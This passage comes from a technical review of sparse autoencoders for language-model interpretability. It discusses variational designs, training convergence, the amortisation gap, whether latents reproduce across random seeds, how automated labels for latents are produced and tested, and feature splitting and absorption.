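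They expected the noise to help by turning each latent from a point into a blurred area. The latents would then have to move apart to avoid overlapping, which should give a better organised dictionary. Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) had already tried this on a one-layer model, and reported in an August post that it made reconstructions worse.

On Pythia-70M, too, the ordinary autoencoder consistently did better on cross-entropy loss. The vSAE's explained variance was slightly lower, except at k = 256, where the two were equal. The cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions was slightly higher for the vSAE according to the paper's results section, but lower according to its conclusion. These differences are fairly small. The most striking difference was that the vSAE had far more dead latents.

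Baker and Li blame the KL term. They think the reparameterisation trick is unlikely to have done the damage because it only lets gradients pass through a random draw. The KL term penalises every latent, including those that Top-K doesn't select. A latent that isn't selected gets no gradient from the reconstruction, but the penalty still pulls its mean towards zero. With β = 1 and a mean of 0.8, the pull is 0.8. After enough steps, the latent may never be selected again.

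### Noise before selection

This is a reasonable account of how the penalty could kill latents, but it leaves out the effect of the noise. The trick itself is harmless, but random sampling changes the latents' values, and the vSAE samples them before Top-K selects which to keep. Suppose there are four latents with means of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and Top-K keeps two. Without noise, it always keeps the first two. With a standard deviation of 1, one set of random draws might turn the values into 1.2, 0.2, 1.3 and 1.5, so Top-K would keep the last two. The next might give 0.6, 1.5, −0.3 and 0.2, so Top-K would keep the first two again. The same activation would then have two codes with no latent in common.

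How often this happens depends on how far the means are from the cut-off. If the cut-off is fixed, a latent whose mean is one standard deviation above it stays above it on 84 per cent of draws, rising to 99.9 per cent at three standard deviations. The encoder could therefore make the selection more stable by producing larger means, if the decoder directions became shorter to match. But the KL term penalises large means, so a high β makes the selection depend more on chance.

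One could measure the problem by encoding the same token twice and counting the latents that are active both times. Two random sets of 256 latents out of 2,048 would share 32 on average (256 × 256 / 2,048).

The Jaccard index, a common measure of this overlap, divides the number of shared latents by the number that appear in either set. Identical sets score 1, and the chance level here is about 0.07.

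If the overlap were close to chance, the decoder couldn't reconstruct an activation reliably, because the latents that describe it would keep changing. The code would also be little use for explanation, because someone who looked up a word's active latents would get a mostly different list each time.

Top-K selection also makes the noise worse by favouring latents that happened to draw large random numbers. If all 2,048 latents had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the 256 farthest from zero would have an average size of about 2, even though none carried any information. The decoder would receive these values as if they were strong signals.

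BatchTopK should have much the same weakness as Top-K, since it also keeps only a limited number of latents. Noise on one token could even cause a latent on another token to be dropped.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, so noise in one latent can't displace another, but it can change how many are active. A latent with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 exceeds a threshold of 0.2 on 42 per cent of draws. If all 2,048 latents were like this, about 860 would be active on a typical input despite having nothing to represent. Higher thresholds would reduce these false activations, but they would also remove weak signals.

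Choosing the latents from their means and adding noise afterwards would avoid both problems, because the same latents would be active on every pass. The noise would still change their values.

We can't determine from Baker and Li's comparison how much harm the noise did. They changed the sampling and the loss together, so either could have caused a difference in scores. Public implementations of the vSAE also skip the sampling by default. If these runs did too, the small drop in explained variance would be unsurprising, but the experiment would not have tested the effect of noise.

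### Were the vSAE's latents better organised?

The vSAE had some apparent advantages. Its latents looked more spread out on a t-SNE plot, which arranges high-dimensional points on a flat map, and it scored better on SCR. On TPP, deleting its latents did less damage to the other classes but also had less effect on the intended one. Baker and Li conclude that these gains probably reflect the smaller number of live latents rather than better organisation. SCR and TPP are also the two tests that Chanin recommends dropping. When Baker and Li inspected individual latents, they found no large difference in interpretability between the two autoencoders. The August post measured the angles between decoder directions more directly. At k = 64, the average cosine similarity among active latents was 0.0058 for the vSAE and 0.0001 for the ordinary autoencoder. Both values are tiny, but the hypothesis predicted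 that the vSAE's would be lower.

The figure for dead latents also needs some caution. Baker and Li state that the vSAE had 82 per cent fewer live latents (1,227 against 6,970), but they also give a dictionary size of 2,048, which is too small for 6,970 live latents. The counts may come from a wider dictionary, since a preliminary report, *Comparison of Variational Methods in SAEs*, used 8,192 latents. Elsewhere in the paper, Baker and Li count only 1,153 active latents for the ordinary autoencoder. The vSAE may well have had many more dead latents, but the 82 per cent figure shouldn't be cited alongside the benchmark scores.

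### Early tests of other priors and selection rules

The preliminary report also covers other designs, all on a one-layer model. Gaussian, Laplacian and spike-and-slab priors all left all 8,192 latents active when used without Top-K. This is unsurprising for the Gaussian, which has no way to produce zeros. A spike-and-slab prior does, so its failure may have had more to do with the implementation than the prior, and the report suggests that changes to the code could fix the problem.

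With Top-K, a variational run with β = 0.01 reached a final FVE of about 0.72, against 0.71 for the ordinary autoencoder, but the scores fluctuated by around 0.02 between measurements, so this is no evidence of an improvement. If this run used the default setting, which doesn't sample, a β of 0.01 would amount to a very weak L2 penalty, and we would expect the two models to score almost the same. The variational version did worse with BatchTopK, at 0.67 against 0.70, and with JumpReLU. With a gated encoder, its squared error was higher, at about 0.23 against 0.18 for a similar L0. The JumpReLU and gated autoencoders were hard to train, so those gaps may partly reflect poor settings.

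### Do the two results conflict?

Both results could be correct. VAEase has no hard cut-off for noise to disturb, and it removes most of the noise from inactive latents before it reaches the decoder. It also learns each latent's variance, so an active latent can have very little noise, whereas Baker and Li fix every variance at 1. In a vSAE that samples, an inactive latent still has all its noise when the cut-off is applied, so it can displace a latent that carries information.

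Lu and colleagues' results for an ordinary VAE support the same conclusion. The model had no hard cut-off or damping, and it had the highest error of the five models on Pythia activations despite using the most latents. In both papers, adding only a standard KL term made reconstruction worse. Reconstruction improved only when the design also stopped inactive latents from adding noise.

The conditions were also quite different. Baker and Li's dictionary was about seven times as wide as the one in the VAEase experiment, and even their sparsest code kept 64 latents, more than twice as many as Lu and colleagues' Top-K autoencoder. Lu and colleagues used activations from an intermediate layer on varied text, while Baker and Li used first-layer activations on simple stories. Baker and Li tested only one design on one small model, which isn't enough to establish their conclusion that variational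 methods are not a promising direction for sparse autoencoders.

Baker and Li cite VAEase as related work but don't test it, and no published experiment appears to compare the two designs directly. A fair comparison would train both on the same activations, with a dictionary wider than the input, and set VAEase's inactive latents to exactly zero before measuring the error. VAEase is promising, but its advantage comes from a setting that differs importantly from normal use. Until someone runs this comparison, there is little reason to prefer a variational design for reconstruction alone.

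One later design suggests that sampling can work in larger models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic TopK Sparse Autoencoder for Interpreting the Activations of Large Language Models*, tested a Top-K autoencoder with random sampling on GPT-2 and Qwen3. They report a consistently better trade-off than their baselines when only a few latents are active. More latents also stayed alive, the opposite of the vSAE result. They attribute this to the sampling, which helps gradients reach latents that would otherwise receive none. They also found that a latent's value tracked the autoencoder's confidence that its feature was present, which is closer to the uncertainty estimates that made variational methods attractive.

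## When has training converged?

All of these comparisons assume that the autoencoders had finished training. But researchers use "converged" to mean several things, and an autoencoder can meet one definition while being far from meeting another.

| Sense of "converged" | What researchers plot or compute |
|---|---|
| The loss has stopped falling during a run | Squared error or FVE against the number of tokens seen so far |
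| More data no longer helps | Final scores of separate runs with different data budgets |
| A wider dictionary no longer helps | Final error against the number of latents, with L0 held fixed |
| The encoder finds the best code its decoder allows | Error of the encoder's code against that of a code found by search, with the same decoder |
| Separate runs find the same latents | Share of latents in one run that have a close counterpart in another |

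In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional convergence from feature convergence. Training has converged functionally when more data no longer changes an autoencoder's scores, and its features have converged when separate runs yield the same latents.

### Training to convergence or to a compute budget

The usual check for a single run is a curve of reconstruction quality against training tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) plots such curves for five designs over a billion tokens. A flat curve means the run has little left to gain with its current learning rate and dictionary size, though another run with different settings could still do much better.

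Gao and colleagues compared many runs in two ways. They measured L(C), the lowest loss reached with a given compute budget, whether or not the autoencoder had finished improving. They measured L(N), the loss for a given number of latents, by training each autoencoder until its error was within a small margin of its limit. The best learning rate for L(N) was about a quarter of the best one for L(C).

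For GPT-4, the Gao and colleagues fit for compute is

FVU = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084),

where C is the autoencoder's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. At one ten-millionth of that compute, the formula gives 31 per cent of the variance unexplained. A hundred times more compute lowers this to 24 per cent. The exponent is so small that halving the part above 0.09 takes about 3,800 times as much compute.

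L(C) is a sensible target for a language model, because its developers want the best predictions their compute allows. Gao and colleagues call it "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders, because autoencoders are trained for their latents, and reconstruction is only a way of getting them. They would ideally stop training somewhere between L(C) and L(N).

In one set of runs, training to convergence took between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens, depending on the learning rate and the number of latents n. The number of tokens needed grew roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, so an autoencoder with ten times as many latents needs about 4 to 4.5 times as many tokens. With k unchanged, the average latent is then trained on less than half as many activations. Gao and colleagues note that this trend must eventually break, since the amount of data per latent would otherwise approach zero.

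The constant 0.09 in the compute formula is an error floor, like the one in the earlier formula for n and k. The earlier floor was 18 per cent at k = 128 and would fall to 9 per cent only with a k of more than 300,000, so the two fits don't establish where the error stops falling. Gao and colleagues suggest that unstructured noise in the activations could explain the bend, because a wider dictionary hardly helps with noise.

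*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fits power laws without a floor to the error of autoencoders trained on text embeddings. The error falls with dictionary size n as n^(−0.12) to n^(−0.18), depending on k, so doubling the dictionary reduces it by 8 to 12 per cent. The error on these embeddings may have no floor, or the dictionaries may have been too small to reveal one.

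### The amortisation gap

The encoder can also be weak even when the loss curve is flat. Classical sparse coding searches for a new code for every input, adjusting the latent values step by step to reduce the error and the sparsity penalty. A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with one pass through its encoder, which is much faster but can return a worse code. The resulting drop in reconstruction quality is called the amortisation gap, because the computation used to learn one encoder is spread over all the inputs it later encodes.

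The model that stores French, dogs and court cases as directions 120 degrees apart has such a gap. French at strength 2 and dogs at strength 1 give the activation (1.5, 0.87). The simple encoder returned strengths of 1.5, 0 and 0 for this activation. A search using the same decoder directions would find 2, 1 and 0, which reconstruct it exactly.

Better encoder weights can't fully solve this. If at most two concepts are present, the correct value for French is

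ReLU(x₁ + 0.58|x₂|),

where x₁ and x₂ are the activation's coordinates. Dogs make x₂ positive and court cases make it negative, and both make x₁ too small as a measure of French. The encoder therefore has to add something in either case. A standard encoder applies ReLU to a weighted sum, and no single weight on x₂ can do the work of an absolute value.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version. In their setup, features are sparse, but two or more can be present at once. A linear map compresses them into fewer dimensions than there are features, but enough for a search to recover them. An encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity can't recover every code in this setup. The theorem shows that the amortisation gap is greater than zero, but not that it is large. According to *The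 Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

O'Neill and colleagues tested encoders on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time. They gave the encoders the true dictionary and measured how well their latent values correlated with the true ones. An encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the standard one, and a search starting from the standard encoder's code scored highest.

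They then trained three models on 406 million tokens of GPT-2 small activations, each with 16,896 latents:

| Encoder | Normalised error | Average active latents | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (linear and ReLU) | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% |
| Iterative search, 100 steps | 0.070 | about 18.6 | 0% |

The MLP encoder had 10 per cent less error than the standard one while using fewer latents. The search had the highest error but used about half as many latents, so its result isn't directly comparable. The table also doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, because each model learned its own dictionary. The standard encoder was trained with L1, so some of its extra error may come from shrinkage.

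A cleaner way to measure this is to keep a trained dictionary fixed and change only how the codes are found. When Engels and colleagues did this, unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 per cent. For an autoencoder that leaves 20 per cent of the variance unexplained, that is a gain of at most one percentage point. Gao and colleagues made a more limited correction, recomputing only the values of the active latents, and it noticeably improved reconstruction even for Top-K autoencoders.

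Search finds the best combination of the directions in a dictionary without correcting the directions themselves. Two further experiments suggest that this limit helps explain why better search often gains so little. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replaced trained encoders with FISTA, a standard search algorithm, and found no meaningful improvement in recovering the true codes. It made little difference whether the search started from zero or from the encoder's output. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) ran 50 steps of FISTA and found large gains when the dictionary was accurate, but much smaller ones when it was not.

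Search may still be worthwhile during training, where better codes could lead to a better dictionary. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) presents a design with no encoder. This design detected single concepts better than published SAEs despite using much less training data. But it also changes how the dictionary is trained, so search may explain only part of the improvement.

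### Matching latents one to one

To test whether two runs found the same latents, we first have to match the latents in one run to those in the other. Latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one run might correspond to latent 900 in another. The usual approach is to compare their decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Suppose runs A and B each learn three latents, with these similarities:

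| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

If we match each latent in A to its nearest neighbour in B, A1 and A2 are both matched to B1. One-to-one matching uses each latent only once and finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Of the six possible pairings, the best is A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with a total of 2.10. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without checking every possibility, which would be infeasible for thousands of latents.

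Researchers summarise the result in different ways. The average similarity here is 0.70, and with a threshold of 0.7, two of the three pairs (67 per cent) count as shared. A3 and B3 are paired only because no better match is left.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter rule. They match encoder weights and decoder directions separately, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same counterpart and both similarities are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of latents that meet this rule, and also the share that meet a looser one, which only requires the nearest neighbour's similarity to be above 0.7. Percentages from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

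To estimate what chance would produce, *PhysSAE* (2026) calculates the same average for two random dictionaries of equal size. This baseline is low in thousands of dimensions. For 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the nearest neighbour typically has a similarity of only about 0.08.

### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose trained two Top-K autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights. By the strict rule, the two runs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

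Training more autoencoders kept producing new latents. When Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on Pythia with nine different seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Some unmatched latents were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.87). Its assigned partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the two latents had a similarity of only 0.10. On average, though, latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions.

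Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, while wider dictionaries and larger values of k reduced it. ReLU and gated autoencoders trained with L1 also had more overlap than Top-K autoencoders, even at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local minima of the loss. They conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the model's features.

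### Do unstable latents share a subspace?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less pessimistic account. They trained 96 Top-K autoencoders with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, again changing only the starting weights. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

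The average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs. This is much higher than 42 per cent, but the rule here ignores the encoder, the dictionary is half as wide and the language model is different. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

The unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. To allow for this difference, the team deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but deleting the stable ones still did far more damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned substrings more than three times as often as descriptions of stable ones.

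Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable latents come from features that share a small subspace. For example, if many features lie in the same plane, several different sets of directions can cover it about equally well, so runs with different starting weights may learn different sets. They tested this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in one plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

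In GPT-2, the evidence is less direct. The unstable directions effectively filled 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. The main directions of this region in one run also described the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as their own. But 60 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions is about 460, which is not a small subspace. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 per cent of the squared length of a typical direction. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

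If they are right, someone could reliably identify the region an activation lies in, but not the individual latents that describe it. That is better than noise, but a claim about one unstable latent would still depend on the seed.

More training didn't remove the problem. The unstable share fell early on and then levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. The choice of design mattered more:

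| Design | L0 | FVE | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| Top-K | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The most reproducible design had the worst reconstruction, so improving one can make the other worse. Gerasimov and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off. They pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates and started a new autoencoder from the latents most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new autoencoder explained almost as much variance as a standard one, but this method requires training several autoencoders to get one.

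### How much data is enough?

Ghosh and colleagues studied how both kinds of convergence depend on the amount of training data. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. The reference runs used 500 million activations. The smaller runs used 5, 25 or 50 million, a random 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the stream.

Reconstruction came close to the reference early in training. For BatchTopK on Gemma, average loss recovered was 0.007 below the reference at 5 million activations and 0.002 below it at 25 million. But a small gap in loss recovered can be a large relative difference in the remaining damage. In one BatchTopK autoencoder for Qwen3-8B, loss recovered was 0.984 at 5 million activations and 0.989 at 500 million, so the remaining damage at 5 million was 1.6 per cent, almost one and a half times the 1.1 per cent at 500 million.

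Most SAEBench scores did not consistently improve or worsen with more data. Absorption in Gemma's ReLU autoencoders was worse in the reference runs than in any smaller run. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) also suggests that how much data is needed depends on the model. Its method builds a dictionary from a million tokens. On Pythia models, it does about as little damage as SAEs or slightly more, but on Gemma-2 it does substantially more.

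The latents took much longer to settle. Ghosh and colleagues matched each smaller run to the reference with the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose, including the threshold of 0.7 for both encoder and decoder:

| Model | Design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
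| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

The figures depend heavily on the threshold. For BatchTopK on Qwen3-8B at 50 million activations, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the share from 18 to 49 per cent. Even the 5-million-activation run on Gemma learned something related to the reference. Its matched decoder directions had an average similarity of 0.45, and matching by encoder and by decoder gave the same counterpart for two thirds of the latents.

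The amount of data may not have caused all of the difference. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation only once, in batches of 2,048. At that batch size, 5 million activations are enough for about 2,400 updates and 500 million for about 244,000. Unless the smaller runs reused activations, they had a hundredth of the training steps, and their latents may have had too little training to change much.

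The matching tables also lack a comparison between two full-data runs, which would show how high the match rate could go. The 29 per cent match at 50 million would be close to that ceiling if two such runs shared only 35 per cent of their latents, but far below it if they shared 90 per cent. Paulo and Belrose's results make a low ceiling plausible, but they come from a different layer and design.

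The runs may not have been independent either. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same number in both runs (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). This would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights, which would make their latents easier to match. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, whose developers told them that all its autoencoders used the same seed.

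Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a run on a fixed fraction of the data should learn the same directions as a run on all of it, as the total amount of data grows without limit. It has four conditions:

1. **Common objective:** both runs use the same design, preprocessing and loss, and give activations the same weight.
2. **Statistical consistency:** the average loss on each sample approaches the average over all possible activations, whatever the autoencoder's weights.
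3. **Optimisation consistency:** training gets ever closer to the lowest possible loss on its sample.
4. **Identifiability:** all the best solutions have the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from their order, and clearly different directions give a higher loss.

Random sampling makes the first two conditions reasonable. Choosing activations for diversity breaks the first, because it changes which activations count most. When the team tried this on Gemma, the average length of the selected activations rose by 29 per cent at the smallest budget. Reconstruction got worse, although automated interpretability often improved.

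Optimisation consistency is doubtful because training can settle in different local minima. Identifiability fails if several sets of directions fit equally well, as in the plane example. The theorem also applies only in the limit of unlimited data, so we can't use it to judge whether 50 million activations should be enough.

### Consistency as a standard test

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers should routinely report how well separate runs agree. If latents change with the seed, other researchers can't easily replicate findings about them, and someone has to label them again after every run. Agreement between runs would also make published descriptions more credible when the training data is private.

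Their proposed score is the MCC from the section on scoring, computed between two runs instead of against known directions. They reached about 0.80 with Top-K autoencoders on language model activations, and pairs with higher similarity tended to have more similar descriptions. This is compatible with the figure of 30 per cent for Llama, because an average of 0.80 can include many latents below the 0.7 threshold, and the autoencoders were different.

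Song and colleagues also explain why a unique dictionary is possible in principle, even with more latents than dimensions. One requirement is the spark condition, which is met when no two different codes with at most k active latents produce the same activation. The three-concept model fails this for k = 2 if negative values are allowed, because French at 1 and dogs at 1 give the same activation as court cases at −1. If two dictionaries meet the condition and both perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset with k active latents, they are identical except for the order and scale of their directions.

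In a test with 16 artificial features in 8 dimensions, Top-K autoencoders with the correct k scored 0.97 for recovering the true directions, while ReLU autoencoders scored 0.63. Agreement between runs closely tracked this score, which supports using agreement as a stand-in when the true directions are unknown.

Language models are much further from the theorem's assumptions. Reconstruction is not perfect, and nobody knows the correct k. The theorem guarantees uniqueness with a dataset of k × (number of possible sets of k latents)² examples, which is more than 10³⁶⁰ for 16,384 latents and k = 64. Fewer examples may well be enough, but the theorem doesn't prove this. Top-K was more consistent than ReLU in the artificial test, whereas both seed studies on language models found the opposite.

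Agreement between runs can't establish that latents match the model's features. Principal component analysis normally returns the same directions every time, but those directions needn't be the model's features. Checking consistency can, however, reveal some failures that other tests miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the latents could get high scores for automated interpretability, but very few reappeared with another seed.

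## Does each latent stand for one concept?

A latent can have a convincing description without matching anything the model has learned, as the autoencoders for the untrained GPT-2 show. How reliable a description is depends on who wrote it, which examples they used, and how they tested it.

### How a latent gets its label

A dictionary can have millions of latents, far too many for people to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out the procedure:

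1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active.
2. For each latent, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active.
3. Show these to a second language model, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description.
4. Give the description to a language model along with new passages, and ask which of them activate the latent.

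They estimated that labelling a million latents this way would cost $200.

The fourth step has two main versions. In detection, the judge decides whether a whole passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the latent activates on those tokens. Suppose a latent is active on the word "bank", but only in text about rivers. The label "the word bank" would do well at fuzzing because it picks out the right token, but worse at detection because the judge would also accept passages about money.

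A label can also fit a latent's strongest activations and miss the weaker ones. One latent in the paper is active on "return", "circle back", "retreat" and "regression". If it were active in 1,000 passages, and the 100 strongest all contained the word "return", a labeller who saw only the top 40 would write "the word return". This label would look perfect in a test that also used only strong activations, but it would match only about one in ten passages in a random sample of all 1,000.

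Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from a latent's strongest activations were often concise and specific but failed to cover its other activations. Choosing examples at random from a wider range improved coverage, though the labels sometimes described the strongest activations less well. Taking equal numbers of examples from ten bands of activation strength could produce labels too broad to be useful. Some latents also provide few or no examples. In a Gemma 2 9B autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, 15 per cent were never active in the 10 million tokens, and 30 per cent were active no more than 200 times.

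*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses a stricter test. The labeller receives up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. The test then includes passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction is active. Two language models write the descriptions, and each evaluates the other's descriptions.

A label can be accurate without being specific to one latent. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyses the largest public collection of expert human labels and finds that 82.1 per cent of latents "collide", meaning that one description fits several of them. If two latents are both labelled "plural nouns", the label may predict both well, and testing one latent at a time can't reveal that they share it. The paper proposes scoring a label by how well it tells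 latents apart instead.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and grade the evidence for labels similarly. They consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and moderately supported if it predicts activity on unseen text. For stronger support, it must survive counterexamples and distinguish the latent from similar ones.

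*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 to describe a latent using only its decoder direction, without examples of text that activates it. The best model agreed with existing labels for 56 per cent of latents sampled from across the dictionary, and for 80.5 per cent of latents near its start, which a Matryoshka loss pushes to be more general. But the existing labels came from activating examples, so agreement with them doesn't show that a label is correct.

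### Tests against human annotations

A latent is easier to check when we already know which inputs contain the concept, as with the first letter of a word. For each letter, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found the best-matching latent in the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. The comparison used the F1 score, which is high only if a detector has both high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few misses).

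No autoencoder matched the probe. At low L0, with few latents active per token, the letter latents had high precision but missed many words. At high L0, they caught more words but also fired on wrong ones.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, ran a broader test on image models. They used bird photographs that people had annotated with attributes such as "striped belly", and everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each attribute, they found the single latent that matched it best, and then a group of up to three latents, counting the group as active if any of its latents was. The groups consistently matched better than single latents, but all the autoencoders still matched much less well than a linear probe.

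The team also edited images to change one attribute at a time, such as turning a plain belly into a striped one, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off accordingly. For Top-K autoencoders on the bird images, widening the dictionary to 2,048 latents improved the match with the annotations, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply. A latent can match an attribute in ordinary photographs by responding to something that usually accompanies that attribute, such as a particular background. The edits expose this because they leave everything else unchanged.

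These results come from image embeddings and dictionaries of at most 4,096 latents, so they may not carry over to language models. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that in language models, across five datasets, activation values differed more clearly between labelled concepts for latents than for the original neurons. This supports the claim that latents mix concepts less than neurons do, but three known faults suggest that many latents still don't stand for a single concept.

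### Splitting

In a larger dictionary, a single latent for punctuation can be replaced by separate latents for commas and full stops, which researchers call splitting. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the dictionary can then lack a latent for punctuation in general, even if the language model uses that concept.

We can see why in an example where punctuation has the direction (1, 0, 0), commas (0, 1, 0) and full stops (0, 0, 1). A comma gives the activation (1, 1, 0) and a full stop gives (1, 0, 1). With only one latent, the best reconstruction of both is (1, 0.5, 0.5), which leaves a squared error of 0.5 for each. With two latents, along (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), the error is zero and only one latent is active at a time. A third latent for punctuation in general would not reduce the error, and using it would make two latents active instead of one. Punctuation is then represented only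 by the overlap between the two decoder directions, which have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

Splitting is often harmless. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Someone who wants to detect both can use both latents. They detected such splits by training a probe on one latent, then two, and so on. If adding a latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of the split.

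The sparsity objective can also merge unrelated concepts. If "red" and "triangle" often occur together, a "red triangle" latent can represent both with one active latent instead of two. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It found that latents in large dictionaries often broke down into simpler, interpretable parts. Earlier work with the same technique had split a latent for "Einstein" into parts including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A meta-SAE with 2,304 latents also learned directions much like those of an ordinary autoencoder with 3,072. This suggests that the latents in the larger dictionary the meta-SAE was trained on were combinations of the ordinary autoencoder's latents. The paper concludes that no single dictionary size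 gives a complete set of basic units.

### Absorption

Absorption is a more troublesome form of splitting, because the general latent remains but misses some cases. In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it is not active on "short". Latent 1085 is active on variants of "short", and its decoder direction includes a component of the "starts with S" direction. This component is about a fifth as large as in latent 6510, but latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short", so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

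Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction. For example, suppose the direction (1, 0) represents "starts with S" and (0, 1) represents "short". Most S-words give the activation (1, 0), but the word "short" gives (1, 1) because it has both properties.

Without absorption, the autoencoder has one latent for each direction. On "short", both latents have the value 1 and the reconstruction is (1, 1). With absorption, the second latent's decoder direction becomes (1, 1), and the first latent's encoder weights become (1, −1). On "short", the first latent's score is 1 − 1 = 0, so it is inactive, and the second latent alone produces (1, 1). On other S-words, the first latent's score is still 1. Both versions reconstruct every input exactly.

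The saving depends on how often the two properties occur. In the paper's artificial data, the general feature appears in 25 per cent of inputs and the specific one in 5 per cent, always together with the general one:

| Input | Share of inputs | L1 cost without absorption | L1 cost with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| General feature only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Both features | 5% | 2 | 1 |
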